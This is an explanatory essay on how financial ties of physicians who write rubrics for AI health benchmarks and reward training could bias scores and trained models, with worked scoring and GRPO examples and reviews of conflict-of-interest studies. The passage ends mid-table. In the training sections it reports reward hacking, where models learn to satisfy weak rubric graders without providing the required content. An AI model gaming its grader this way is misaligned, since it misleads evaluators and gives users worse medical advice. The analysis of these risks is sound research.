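# Financial conflicts of interest among physicians who write scoring rubrics for AI developers

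## Who writes medical rubrics for AI developers, and what a financial conflict is

AI developers, the companies that build large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, pay physicians to write rubrics for scoring answers to health questions. Each rubric is written for one question and lists criteria, which are things the answer should or should not do, each with positive or negative points. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets. Developers use the scores to compare models. They can also use them as the reward in training, so that a model gradually learns to give answers that score higher.

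A rubric writer is a physician whom a developer or its contractor pays to write, weight or review criteria. Rubric writers may also take money from companies whose drugs and devices come up in the questions. Medical societies have dealt with the same situation for years among the physicians who write their clinical guidelines, but the matter is much less settled for rubrics.

An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a user writes: "I'm 58 and have type 2 diabetes. I take metformin, but my HbA1c is still 8.1%. What should I take next?" (HbA1c is a blood measure of average sugar over roughly three months.) A physician might write this rubric:

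| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks about heart and kidney disease, which affect the choice of the next drug | +8 |
| Explains that several kinds of drug could be added, including older and cheaper tablets | +6 |
| Mentions a weekly injection of a GLP-1 drug, a newer class that also reduces weight, as one option | +4 |
| Tells the user to stop metformin without seeing a doctor | −9 |

Hardly any physician would object to the penalty for stopping metformin. But competent physicians will disagree about whether the injection should earn four points or eight, and whether the line should call it "one option" or "the preferred option". The companies that sell the injections have a stake in which view prevails.

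### Why developers score health answers this way

Older medical tests for AI models used exam questions, but models became so good at them that there is little left to measure. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a Stanford researcher says scores on the usual multiple-choice tests are close to 100 percent. HealthBench, OpenAI's replacement, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

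Multiple-choice questions also miss much of what physicians do. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) argue that the format reduces clinical reasoning to picking one option, so it gives a model little guidance on weighing competing diagnoses or planning a treatment. A full reference answer written by an expert gives more detail, but it shows only one good answer even when several would be acceptable. A rubric lists the properties a good answer should have and leaves the wording open.

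When training a model on mathematics or programming, a developer can automatically check whether a result is right or whether code passes its tests, and reward the model accordingly. The diabetes question above has no such check. A common workaround is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models tend to reward superficial features like length and formatting. They tried rubrics as the reward instead. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision, because the generic list missed what each question required.

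Gunjal and colleagues' result is relevant to conflicts of interest, although they were not studying them. A drug company has nothing to gain from a criterion about concision, but a criterion specific enough to be useful in training will often have to specify which treatment suits which patient, and a financial tie could matter there.

Physicians do not write every rubric. Paying an expert for every question is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write most of their rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each. In one comparison, they trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8 percent. Models trained with model-written rubrics scored about the same (35.9 percent) when the model writing the rubrics was given a reference answer, and lower (32.0 percent) when it was not.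 If a physician wrote the reference answer, the physician's opinion can still reach the trained model through a model-written rubric.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, also consider physicians' rubrics well grounded but too expensive to commission for every question, so they use generated ones. Yang and colleagues cut costs differently, by condensing physician-written criteria from HealthBench into 29 general principles, one of which is to stay faithful to the evidence supplied, such as a patient's laboratory results. A preference for one drug would probably be lost in that much condensing, but they did not test for it.

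### Who writes the criteria

OpenAI works with its own network of more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, who had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That averages about 2,700 responses each, though the physicians surely don't share the work evenly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported over 600,000 responses in January, so the reviewing is ongoing.

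These figures count reviews, and reviewing an answer is a different job from writing a rubric. But OpenAI says the physicians' feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria", and when it announced its products for hospitals, it wrote that the feedback had "directly informed model training" (OpenAI, 2026). "Informed" could mean that rubric scores served as the reward, or only that staff read the comments and adjusted the training data.

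For HealthBench the link between physician and criterion is plainer. Fierce Healthcare gives 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, or about 185 criteria per physician. One person's share of the whole is tiny. On a narrow topic it could be much larger: an even split of the network would put only about ten physicians in each specialty, and one or two of them might write most of what the rubrics contain on, say, a particular class of heart drug. (This is arithmetic on OpenAI's totals, and the real split may look quite different.)

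Developers also find physicians through contractors. More public detail is available about Mercor than about the others. It is a San Francisco company that recruits professionals of all kinds to train and test AI models. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* names OpenAI and Anthropic among its clients. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States. According to *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), Mercor's experts create a rubric after consulting other experts in their field and grade a model's responses with it, and training then pushes the model towards good grades. Consulting colleagues should reduce the influence of one physician's preference for a product, unless the colleagues share that preference or have the same sponsor.

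In its *Physician* advertisement, Mercor seeks a practising US physician with at least three years' experience to "develop diagnostic cases and create rubrics to score responses effectively". The pay is $130 an hour for 20 to 40 hours a week over at least three months, or about $34,000 to $68,000 for the minimum term. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* advertisement lists rubrics, realistic patient cases and "gold-standard" answers as part of the work, and offers $130 to $180 an hour for internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology.

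Eligibility and pay vary by listing. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a standing pool at $115 to $150 an hour, requires board certification and an active, unrestricted licence, although final-year residents and fellows may apply. An older listing that the company is archiving, Mercor's *Medical Expert*, required two years of clinical practice in the US and offered top performers a bonus of $30 an hour. A newer pool under the same title, Mercor's *Medical Expert*, also accepts nurses, dentists and pharmacists, at $60 to $180. Physicians outside the US seem to earn less, since Mercor's *Healthcare Expert* offered international physicians $100. FindMyRemote's *Clinical Specialist* lists contract work at $180 to $300 an hour, including grading answers against structured rubrics.

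Mercor's listings for US physicians include conditions on credentials, licence and experience, but none on payments from drug or device companies. Mercor could still ask about such payments in its application form, interview or contract.

Other recruiters advertise on medical societies' job boards. Outlier, a contractor that names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as partners, has used the Radiological Society of North America's board to seek physicians to write clinical questions and rank model answers. *Cardiologist (Remote)*, an advertisement on the American College of Cardiology's board, seeks cardiologists to evaluate models for an unnamed AI laboratory. The College also publishes clinical guidelines, so some physicians who see the advertisement may have sat on a guideline panel and declared their industry payments to it.

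### When a tie is a conflict

A financial conflict of interest is a financial tie that creates a risk of biased judgment on a given topic, whether or not bias occurs. For example, a cardiologist who consults for a maker of artificial heart valves has a conflict when she writes criteria about valve surgery, but not when she writes about a child's fever.

A financial conflict creates a risk of bias, but a payment does not prove that a physician slanted a criterion. The company may have hired her because she already thought well of its valve, and she might have written the same criterion without being paid. Reading the criterion will rarely show whether the money influenced her, since an unpaid colleague could hold the same view. Her own assurance that it didn't is not enough either, because people are poor judges of what influences them. Conflict rules therefore apply to the financial tie itself,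 which an outsider can check, without requiring proof of bias.

Three kinds of financial tie come up around medical rubrics, and they are easy to run together.

**Industry payments** are money or anything else of value that a maker of drugs, devices or medical supplies gives to a physician, such as a lunch, a speaking fee or a consulting contract. In the diabetes rubric, a physician who gives paid talks for the maker of a weekly injection might award eight points if the response "recommends a weekly GLP-1 injection as the next step", where a colleague would have awarded four if it "mentions" one. Or she might leave out the line about cheaper tablets. The omission would be harder to catch, because a reviewer would see only sensible criteria in the finished rubric.

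A **developer fee** is what the AI developer or its contractor pays for rubric work. Every paid rubric writer has this financial tie. It favours no particular drug, but it gives the writer a reason to please whoever assigns the next project. A physician who senses that the developer wants answers to feel complete might drop a criterion that rewards sending the user to a doctor. Writers may also have a reason to make the model fail. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a report on this labour market by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write cases hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer. A physician hoping for a bonus could add a criterion about an obscure drug interaction because models miss it, even though the patient in the case doesn't need to hear about it.

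A developer's own business ties can create a conflict even when the physician has none. OpenAI names Amgen and Moderna among the life sciences companies it works with, and Fierce Healthcare reports a project with Sanofi on recruiting patients for clinical trials. ChatGPT Health, the company's consumer health product, connects to a Weight Watchers app with meal plans for people on GLP-1 drugs. A developer with such a partner could add three points to the diabetes rubric for suggesting the partner's app, or could tell its writers to favor the injection. Nothing in these sources suggests that OpenAI has done either. If it did, the developer would have to declare it, because physicians' declarations would not reveal it.

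Medicine has more practice handling industry payments than any other financial tie. Panels that write clinical guidelines for medical societies or public bodies commonly require their members to declare these payments. In the United States, outsiders can check the declarations against Open Payments, a public federal register of what drug and device makers report paying individual physicians. The register would not normally include fees from AI developers.

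Neither OpenAI's posts nor Mercor's listings show how many rubric writers receive industry payments, or on what topics those physicians write. It is also an open question what an audit of the writers in Open Payments would find, and whether they should have to disclose payments, as guideline authors do. AI developers recruit from the same profession as guideline panels, so if they have no such disclosure rules, the reason needs explaining.

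## How one physician's criterion changes a score or a trained model

After a physician drafts a criterion, colleagues may review it, the grader applies it, and a formula turns the grader's verdicts into a score. A conflict of interest enters when the physician drafts the criterion, but how much damage it does depends mostly on the later steps.

### From a draft line to a score

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government-hosted version of OpenAI's test, works through one example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she might need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for made-up clinical information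 and 2 for an overly technical explanation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that points across HealthBench range from −10 to +10.

The grader reads the conversation together with a single criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. It then does the same for the next criterion, so one conversation can take 10 to 20 separate calls. The grader never has to decide whether needle anxiety is more important than monitoring, because the physicians settled that when they set the points. The score is then:

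score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (total of the positive points)

The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and neither of the two negative criteria, so it scores 22/22, or 1. If it had also invented a laboratory result, it would have scored (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. A bad enough answer can score below zero, but Inspect Evals clips the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

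*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this compensatory scoring, meaning that points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. The formula also has no term for anything the rubric leaves out, so an answer that ignores a side effect loses no points if no criterion mentions it.

A physician with a tie to a drug company can bias a rubric, deliberately or not, by raising the points for the company's drug or omitting a cheaper option. She can also add a criterion about the drug where a colleague would have written none, name the product when the class of drug would do, or leave out one of the drug's harms. None of this would look odd in HealthBench, where 39 percent of criteria concern completeness and 33 percent accuracy, because a criterion that rewards naming a suitable drug could pass for either kind.

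### A worked example

Take the 58-year-old on metformin again, whose HbA1c is still 8.1 percent. Suppose a rubric writer produces these four positive criteria ("Brand X" stands for one of several weekly GLP-1 injections):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks about heart and kidney disease | +10 |
| Tells the user to keep taking metformin for now | +8 |
| Recommends Brand X | +7 |
| Says when to repeat the HbA1c test and see the doctor | +5 |

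Answer A suggests a weekly GLP-1 injection and mentions that cheaper tablets exist. It names no brand but meets every other criterion, so it scores 23/30, or 0.767. Answer B names Brand X but gives no follow-up advice and doesn't mention cheaper tablets. It scores 25/30, or 0.833.

So B wins, although I would expect most physicians to prefer A. Small changes to the rubric reverse the result:

| Version of the rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
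|---|---|---|
| As written | 23/30 = 0.767 | 25/30 = 0.833 |
| No line about the brand | 23/23 = 1.000 | 18/23 = 0.783 |
| 7 points for any drug of the class | 30/30 = 1.000 | 25/30 = 0.833 |
| Brand X worth 4 points | 23/27 = 0.852 | 22/27 = 0.815 |
| Extra line: 6 points for mentioning cheaper tablets | 29/36 = 0.806 | 25/36 = 0.694 |

In the fourth row, the order changes because the brand line is now worth less than the 5-point follow-up line. A reviewer who thinks 7 points is a little generous might let it stand, without noticing that anything above 5 puts B ahead of A. The last row adds the missing line about cheaper tablets, which is enough to put A back in front. Omitting that line therefore changed the order, even though the rubric as written contains no false statement about cheaper tablets.

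The brand line barely changes the score on a whole benchmark. It is worth 7/30, or 0.233, on its own item, but it moves the average over 5,000 items by only about 0.00005. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 0.02 when it tests models on 250 conversations, which would shrink to roughly 0.0045 on all 5,000, still about a hundred times larger than the brand line's effect. Breaking the score down by theme doesn't make the effect much easier to detect, because HealthBench's seven themes are categories like emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, not diseases or drug classes.

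Suppose 20 of the 5,000 items concern weekly injections, and the same physician put a similar line in ten of them. A model that always names Brand X would score an average of 0.117 higher on those 20 items than an otherwise identical model that never does, but its headline score would be only 0.0005 higher. A conflict that matters a good deal to people asking about one kind of drug can therefore be hard to detect from the headline score.

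This conclusion assumes that every rubric has 30 positive points, the grader always recognises the brand correctly, and the two models differ in nothing else. The figures of 20 and ten are invented. HealthBench is an open dataset, so someone could replace them with real figures by counting the criteria that name a product.

A smaller benchmark gives each criterion more influence. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later test for clinical work, has 1,135 criteria, while the original HealthBench has 48,562. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. One biased criterion is still unlikely to close that 1.1-point gap, but a few dozen with a similar bias might.

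### When the score becomes the reward

Averaging over thousands of questions offers much less protection in training, because the model learns from one question at a time. Most of the work on rubric rewards uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, give the standard calculation:

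advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the diabetes question, two like A and two like B. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the A answers get an advantage of −1 and the B answers get +1. Their scores differ by only two points out of 30, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the difference. The advantage also applies to the whole text of an answer, so training would reinforce B's omission of follow-up advice along with its use of the brand name.

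The criterion can have a stronger effect on training when few answers name the brand. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. If 15 of them score 23/30 and one also names Brand X and scores 30/30, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, and the others get about −0.26. These advantages would be the same if naming the brand were worth only one point, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the gap. The number of points matters when the answers also differ on other criteria, as they usually do. If all or none of the answers name the brand, the criterion has no effect on the advantages.

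These figures use the population standard deviation (the sample version gives ±0.87 for the group of four). They also describe a single update, and GRPO limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from the starting model. The model would probably develop a lasting preference for the brand only if the brand earned points on many related questions, or if the model generalised from a few. None of the experiments below planted slanted criteria to measure how many are needed to create such a preference, though that seems like the obvious experiment to run.

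The closest evidence comes from a study of grading errors. Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that correcting one wrongly awarded criterion can flip the sign of an answer's advantage, so that training discourages an answer it would otherwise have reinforced. The arithmetic is the same for a criterion that should not have been in the rubric.

### Who wrote the criteria in the training experiments

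Several papers from 2026 use physicians' criteria as the reward in training. Lan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, trained four sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on 4,000 HealthBench examples and tested them on the remaining 1,000, with a larger Qwen3 model as the grader. They compared combining all the criteria into one reward with training on one category at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness. Training by category scored higher at every size, with 0.576 against 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 against 0.762 for the largest.

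Training in stages by category could also give a slanted criterion more weight during its category's stage. In the diabetes rubric, the Brand X criterion is worth 7 of 30 points, or 23 percent. If only the brand and follow-up criteria were in the completeness category, it would be worth 7 of 12 points, or 58 percent, during that stage.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench and had three stronger models check the results on separate questions. The reward rose during training while the stronger models' scores fell, partly because the graders gave credit for content the answers did not contain. When they removed the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit, one grader still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time and the other 69.8 percent.

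A model trained on a physician's criterion may learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the physician asked. I suspect that criteria naming a brand affect a model's behaviour more reliably than most, because a grader can easily check whether "Brand X" appears in an answer. If the criterion is "explains the cheaper options in light of the patient's circumstances", the grader might also accept a vague sentence about cost.

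Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research used a system called RubricsTree. A panel of experts led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real user queries and settled on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged as a tree. Software picks the relevant criteria for each question. Using the criteria as a training reward raised test scores by 66.7 percent for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, 55.3 percent for one with 1.7 billion, and 40.3 percent for one with 4 billion.

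RubricsTree divides each branch's weight equally among the branches or criteria below it, so an expert with a conflict of interest can't favour a criterion by assigning it more points. But she could still favour it by placing it in a branch with fewer criteria. If two branches each hold half the weight, a criterion in a branch of two gets 25 percent of the total, while a criterion in a branch of ten gets 5 percent.

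Other experiments use physicians' criteria only for testing. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on heart questions with rubrics that GPT-4o had written for Gunjal and colleagues' project. They tested it on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, where its accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502. A slanted criterion in HealthBench could have changed that result slightly, but it could not have taught the model to prefer a drug, because the model never trained on it. A model also wrote the rubrics that Zhu and colleagues train on, so the individual criteria have no human author with a payment record.

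All of these are research models. They show that training on physicians' criteria works, but not that any company's product is trained on a particular set of rubrics. OpenAI's remark that physician feedback informed its training doesn't establish whether ChatGPT is.

A stronger grader does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with a weak grader and with a strong one. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But even with the strong grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't have it preferred the original model. The trained model's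 answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues were not studying conflicts of interest, and I see no reason to think payments caused the gaps in their rubrics. But if a physician left a drug's side effects out of a rubric because of a payment, the rubric would have the same kind of gap, and training with it would not reward the model for mentioning those side effects.

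### What other physicians can catch

The usual remedy for one person's bias is to ask more people. For example, HealthBench Professional uses several levels of physician scoring, according to The Decoder. Whether this helps with financial conflicts depends on how many of the reviewers have the same ones.

Suppose a fair value for the Brand X line is 4 points, and each reviewer's proposed number differs from it because of bias and random error, which is as likely to be high as low. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points for each reviewer, it falls to 1 for the average of four independent reviewers and 0.2 for the average of a hundred. If one reviewer in ten has a bias of +3 points, the average rises by only 0.3. But if all of them have it, the average settles around 7, and adding reviewers reduces the random error but not the bias.

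Reviewers from a small specialty could share a bias if one company pays many of the specialty's leading physicians. The next section covers whether such payments affect judgment. Paid rubric writers also all receive a fee from the developer, so having them review each other's work won't average out any bias the fee causes.

Reviewers also tend to react only to the criteria already in a rubric. They can question the 7 points for Brand X, but they may not notice that the rubric never mentions cheaper tablets. Having a second physician write a rubric from scratch, without seeing the first, would make such omissions easier to find, but it would roughly double the cost of writing.

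Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgments by 186 physicians on whether particular answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was due to the individual case or to chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

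I don't think the study shows that individual physicians and their conflicts of interest hardly matter. The physicians graded answers against existing criteria and did not decide what the criteria should be. The 2.4 percent also reflects only how strict or lenient a physician is overall. A cardiologist who is generous only towards one company's valve would look average on that measure, and her bias would be somewhere in the 81.8 percent. A bias that all the physicians share would produce no disagreement.

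The data are also limited for this purpose. In 94.1 percent of cases only two physicians graded the answer, so when they disagreed there was no majority to compare either grade against. The physicians are anonymous, so the analysis could not compare those who take industry payments with those who don't.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty. Clearer questions should therefore reduce some of the random disagreement, which would make a real bias a little easier to see.

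Another safeguard is to keep only the criteria that physicians agree on. Inspect Evals includes a version of HealthBench with 3,671 conversations and 34 such consensus criteria, on matters like referring emergencies and asking for missing information. So few criteria have to apply to many different conversations, so they are unlikely to mention Brand X. I expect this works quite well against product bias, but mostly because it removes the specific advice along with the bias. Gunjal and colleagues also found that generic criteria did poorly as a reward, so a developer that wants its model to give good advice on particular drugs will need criteria about those drugs.

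### Tying criteria to evidence

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench's reliance on physicians' opinions risks building in regional biases and individual clinicians' idiosyncrasies. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, where guidelines may differ and neglected tropical diseases get little coverage. They propose linking each rubric to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence.

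The criticism applies even if no one takes money, but it is stronger if someone does. When a criterion rests only on its writer's opinion, a reviewer has nothing else to check it against.

How far do physicians' criteria depart from guidelines in practice? *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, checked all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, using a language model and some manual verification:

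| Result of the check | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical (formatting, for example) | 150 |

Guidelines supported about 89 percent of the clinical criteria, or 86 percent after a cautious allowance for errors in the check. This is fairly reassuring about the physicians' general competence. The 28 contradictions would be a sensible place to start looking for conflicts of interest, but they have many possible innocent explanations, such as a newer trial or a different country's practice.

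The 881 supported criteria may also reflect conflicts of interest. If a guideline lists five acceptable drugs, it supports a criterion that rewards naming just one of them. The check would pass the Brand X line but would not test whether its 7 points, or the omission of the other four drugs, were justified. Someone would have to compare the whole rubric with the whole recommendation to catch that.

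A more thorough alternative is to derive the rubric directly from the guideline. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, call manual rubrics subjective and hard to scale, and they built an automated system to replace them. It used the lung cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, to produce 92 questions and 1,691 criteria with citations. The researchers report 90 percent agreement with clinicians' judgment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) still relies on physicians to write the rubric, but links each medical criterion to a versioned source passage.

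Chen and colleagues also fail any answer that makes a catastrophic error, however many points it earns elsewhere. Points for mentioning a brand name would therefore not make up for dangerous advice, provided that the rubric lists the danger.

Guidelines, though, give no clear answer where evidence is sparse or conflicting. Only 7 of the 92 questions in *GAPS* are of this kind, but a physician's judgment, and therefore a physician's conflict of interest, can have the most influence on them.

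Rubrics derived from guidelines can also inherit conflicts of interest from the physicians who wrote the guidelines, some of whom may have taken payments from companies whose drugs they recommend. If a guideline panel favoured Brand X, the rubric will too, even if nobody who worked on the rubric has industry ties. When a criterion cites the guideline, a reviewer can trace the preference to the panel and look up what its members declared. But the citation also makes the criterion look neutral, so the reviewer may be less inclined to check.

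## Whether industry payments change what physicians recommend

Industry payments to guideline panel members or rubric writers matter mainly if they affect judgment. We have found no study so far that compares the criteria of rubric writers with and without such payments, though a fuller search might find one. The available evidence comes from studies of physicians who wrote guidelines and editorials, advised regulators on new drugs, or prescribed drugs.

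### Guidelines, editorials and committee votes

Written recommendations are the closest thing to rubric criteria, because in both a physician writes what someone else should do. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of four kinds of document and compared how often documents with and without financial conflicts of interest favoured the drug or device in question.

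The measure is the relative risk. A value of 1.26 means that favourable recommendations were 26 percent more common in documents with conflicts than in those without. Each value has a 95 percent confidence interval, and if the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| What they compared | Relative risk (95% interval) | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 86 clinical guidelines | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) | Yes |
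| 629 advisory committee reports | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) | Yes, just |
| 284 opinion pieces, such as editorials | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) | Yes |
| 457 narrative reviews (summaries of research without a systematic search) | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) | Yes |
| All four kinds together | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) | No |
| 17,816 votes by individual committee members | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) | No |

For guidelines, the review also reports a "number needed to read" of 9.1, which means that someone who reads nine guidelines with conflicts instead of nine without will find about one more favourable recommendation. Combined with the relative risk, this implies roughly 53 favourable recommendations per hundred guidelines with conflicts and 42 per hundred without.

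The result is clear only when the four document types are combined, and the researchers decided on that analysis after the review was under way. Combining the studies also can't remove a bias that they share.

Industry ties and favourable recommendations may well have a common cause. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents differed in ways other than their conflicts. For instance, some covered different cancer drugs for different uses, or the same diabetes drug in adults, children and pregnant women. If physicians with industry ties tend to write about newer drugs that work well, their recommendations will look more favourable even if the money has no influence. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

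Two of the smaller studies avoid part of this problem because each compared one guideline with conflicts to one without. One pair dealt with efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. In both pairs, only the guideline with conflicts was favourable. This suggests that conflicts may affect recommendations, but two pairs are very little evidence.

Other weaknesses would make the association look too small. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on disclosures in the documents themselves, and authors often leave payments out. An author with an undeclared payment then counts as having no conflict, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

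*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a paper for people who use guidelines, takes the table's interval for guidelines to mean that the real influence of conflicts remains uncertain. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a summary of the same review, advises patients and doctors to prefer documents by authors without financial conflicts where they can. The two positions are compatible, because a reader loses little by choosing an unconflicted document that is equally good, so the advice can be sensible even on weak evidence.

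One of the 21 studies examined authors' specialties as well as their financial conflicts. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist author recommended routine screening about twice as often (ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists often earn part of their living from screening, so their interest in it is financial as well as professional. A rubric writer could similarly favor her own specialty's procedures, and a register of industry payments would not reveal it.

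### What physicians prescribe

Prescribing is less similar to rubric writing, but there is far more data on it. US researchers can match Open Payments records with claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, physicians who took payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs. No study had only null results. All 25 studies that checked whether larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing found some evidence that they did. The results are very consistent, but every study was observational, 21 of the 36 had a serious risk of bias, and studies that found nothing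 may not have been published.

The payments are often small. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) covered 279,669 physicians and four brand-name drugs, including a statin and two drugs for high blood pressure. The physicians received 63,524 payments connected with those drugs. UCSF (2016), the university that publicised the study, reported that 95 percent of the payments were meals, which cost less than $20 on average.

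DeJong and colleagues compared physicians who had accepted a meal promoting one of the drugs with physicians who had not. The Hospitalist's *Do we need to study physician and industry relations?* reports that physicians who accepted a single meal were about 1.7 times as likely to choose nebivolol over other beta-blockers, and 1.5 times as likely to choose olmesartan over its alternatives. The meal probably didn't cause all of this difference, because sales representatives have good reason to bring lunch to physicians who already like the drug, and a comparison at one point in time can't show whether the meal or the preference came first.

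Some estimates are small. *Association of Industry Payments to Physicians With the Prescribing of Brand-name Statins* examined 2,444 Massachusetts physicians. Those without payments had a median brand-name prescribing rate of 17.8 percent, and each $1,000 in payments was associated with an increase of 0.1 percent. Part of the difference from the meals study comes from how the effect was measured. If a first lunch influences prescribing more than later payments do, an average per $1,000 will hide most of the effect.

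The newest of these studies, *Industry Payments to Cardiologists Are Associated With Higher Medicare Spending* (Ellenbogen and colleagues, 2026), covers 26,805 cardiologists, about 82 percent of whom received at least one payment in 2022. The mean was $3,958 and the median only $409, because a few cardiologists received very large sums. After adjustment for specialty, state and how ill the patients were, each additional $10,000 in payments was associated with $14.10 more in Medicare spending per patient (interval $11.90 to $16.30), or about 6 percent of the $244 average. At the same rate, the median payment corresponds to a difference of 58 cents per patient.

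Leaving out cardiologists with no payments and capping the largest sums raised the figure to $77.40 per $10,000. A handful of highly paid cardiologists are therefore unlikely to have produced the association, but the change also shows how much the size of the estimate depends on modelling choices. The study measured professional fees, not use of the paying companies' products. A cardiologist who does many procedures will generate higher fees and also attract more interest from device makers. The study is therefore less informative about who favours a particular brand than its size suggests.

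### Influence or selection

Companies may be paying physicians who already favour their products. For example, an insulin maker might buy lunches for physicians because they already prescribe a lot of insulin. The payments would then be a result of the physicians' preference rather than its cause.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2021) matched physicians who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with physicians who did not, by sex, specialty, experience and type of medical school. The study included 102,590 physicians. In 2017, those who had received payments averaged 134.5 insulin claims, compared with 76.8 for the others.

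But the physicians with payments had increased their claims by only 2.4 more than the others since 2016. So about 55 of the 58 extra claims were already there the year before. When Inoue and colleagues instead adjusted for how many diabetes drugs each physician had prescribed in 2016, the gap came to 3.9 claims. Among physicians who had no recorded long-acting insulin claims in 2016, it was 3.6. (The public data leave out records with fewer than 11 claims, so some of these physicians may have prescribed a little.)

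The figure of 2.4 claims is better read as the association with one more year of payments than as the full effect of payments. The other 55 claims may not all be due to selection, because many of the same physicians had probably accepted lunches before 2016, and any effect of those lunches is part of the gap that already existed.

A stronger design compares the same physician's decisions with and without a recent payment. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, studied four situations in which an oncologist might use a drug that guidelines discourage or that costs more without working better. They first compared patients whose oncologist had received a payment related to the drug in the previous year with patients whose oncologist had not. They then compared patients of the same oncologist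 who were diagnosed within a year after a payment with those who were not. The second comparison controls for anything constant about the oncologist, such as training or a general liking for new drugs.

| Use of the drug | Patients | Between oncologists | Within the same oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|
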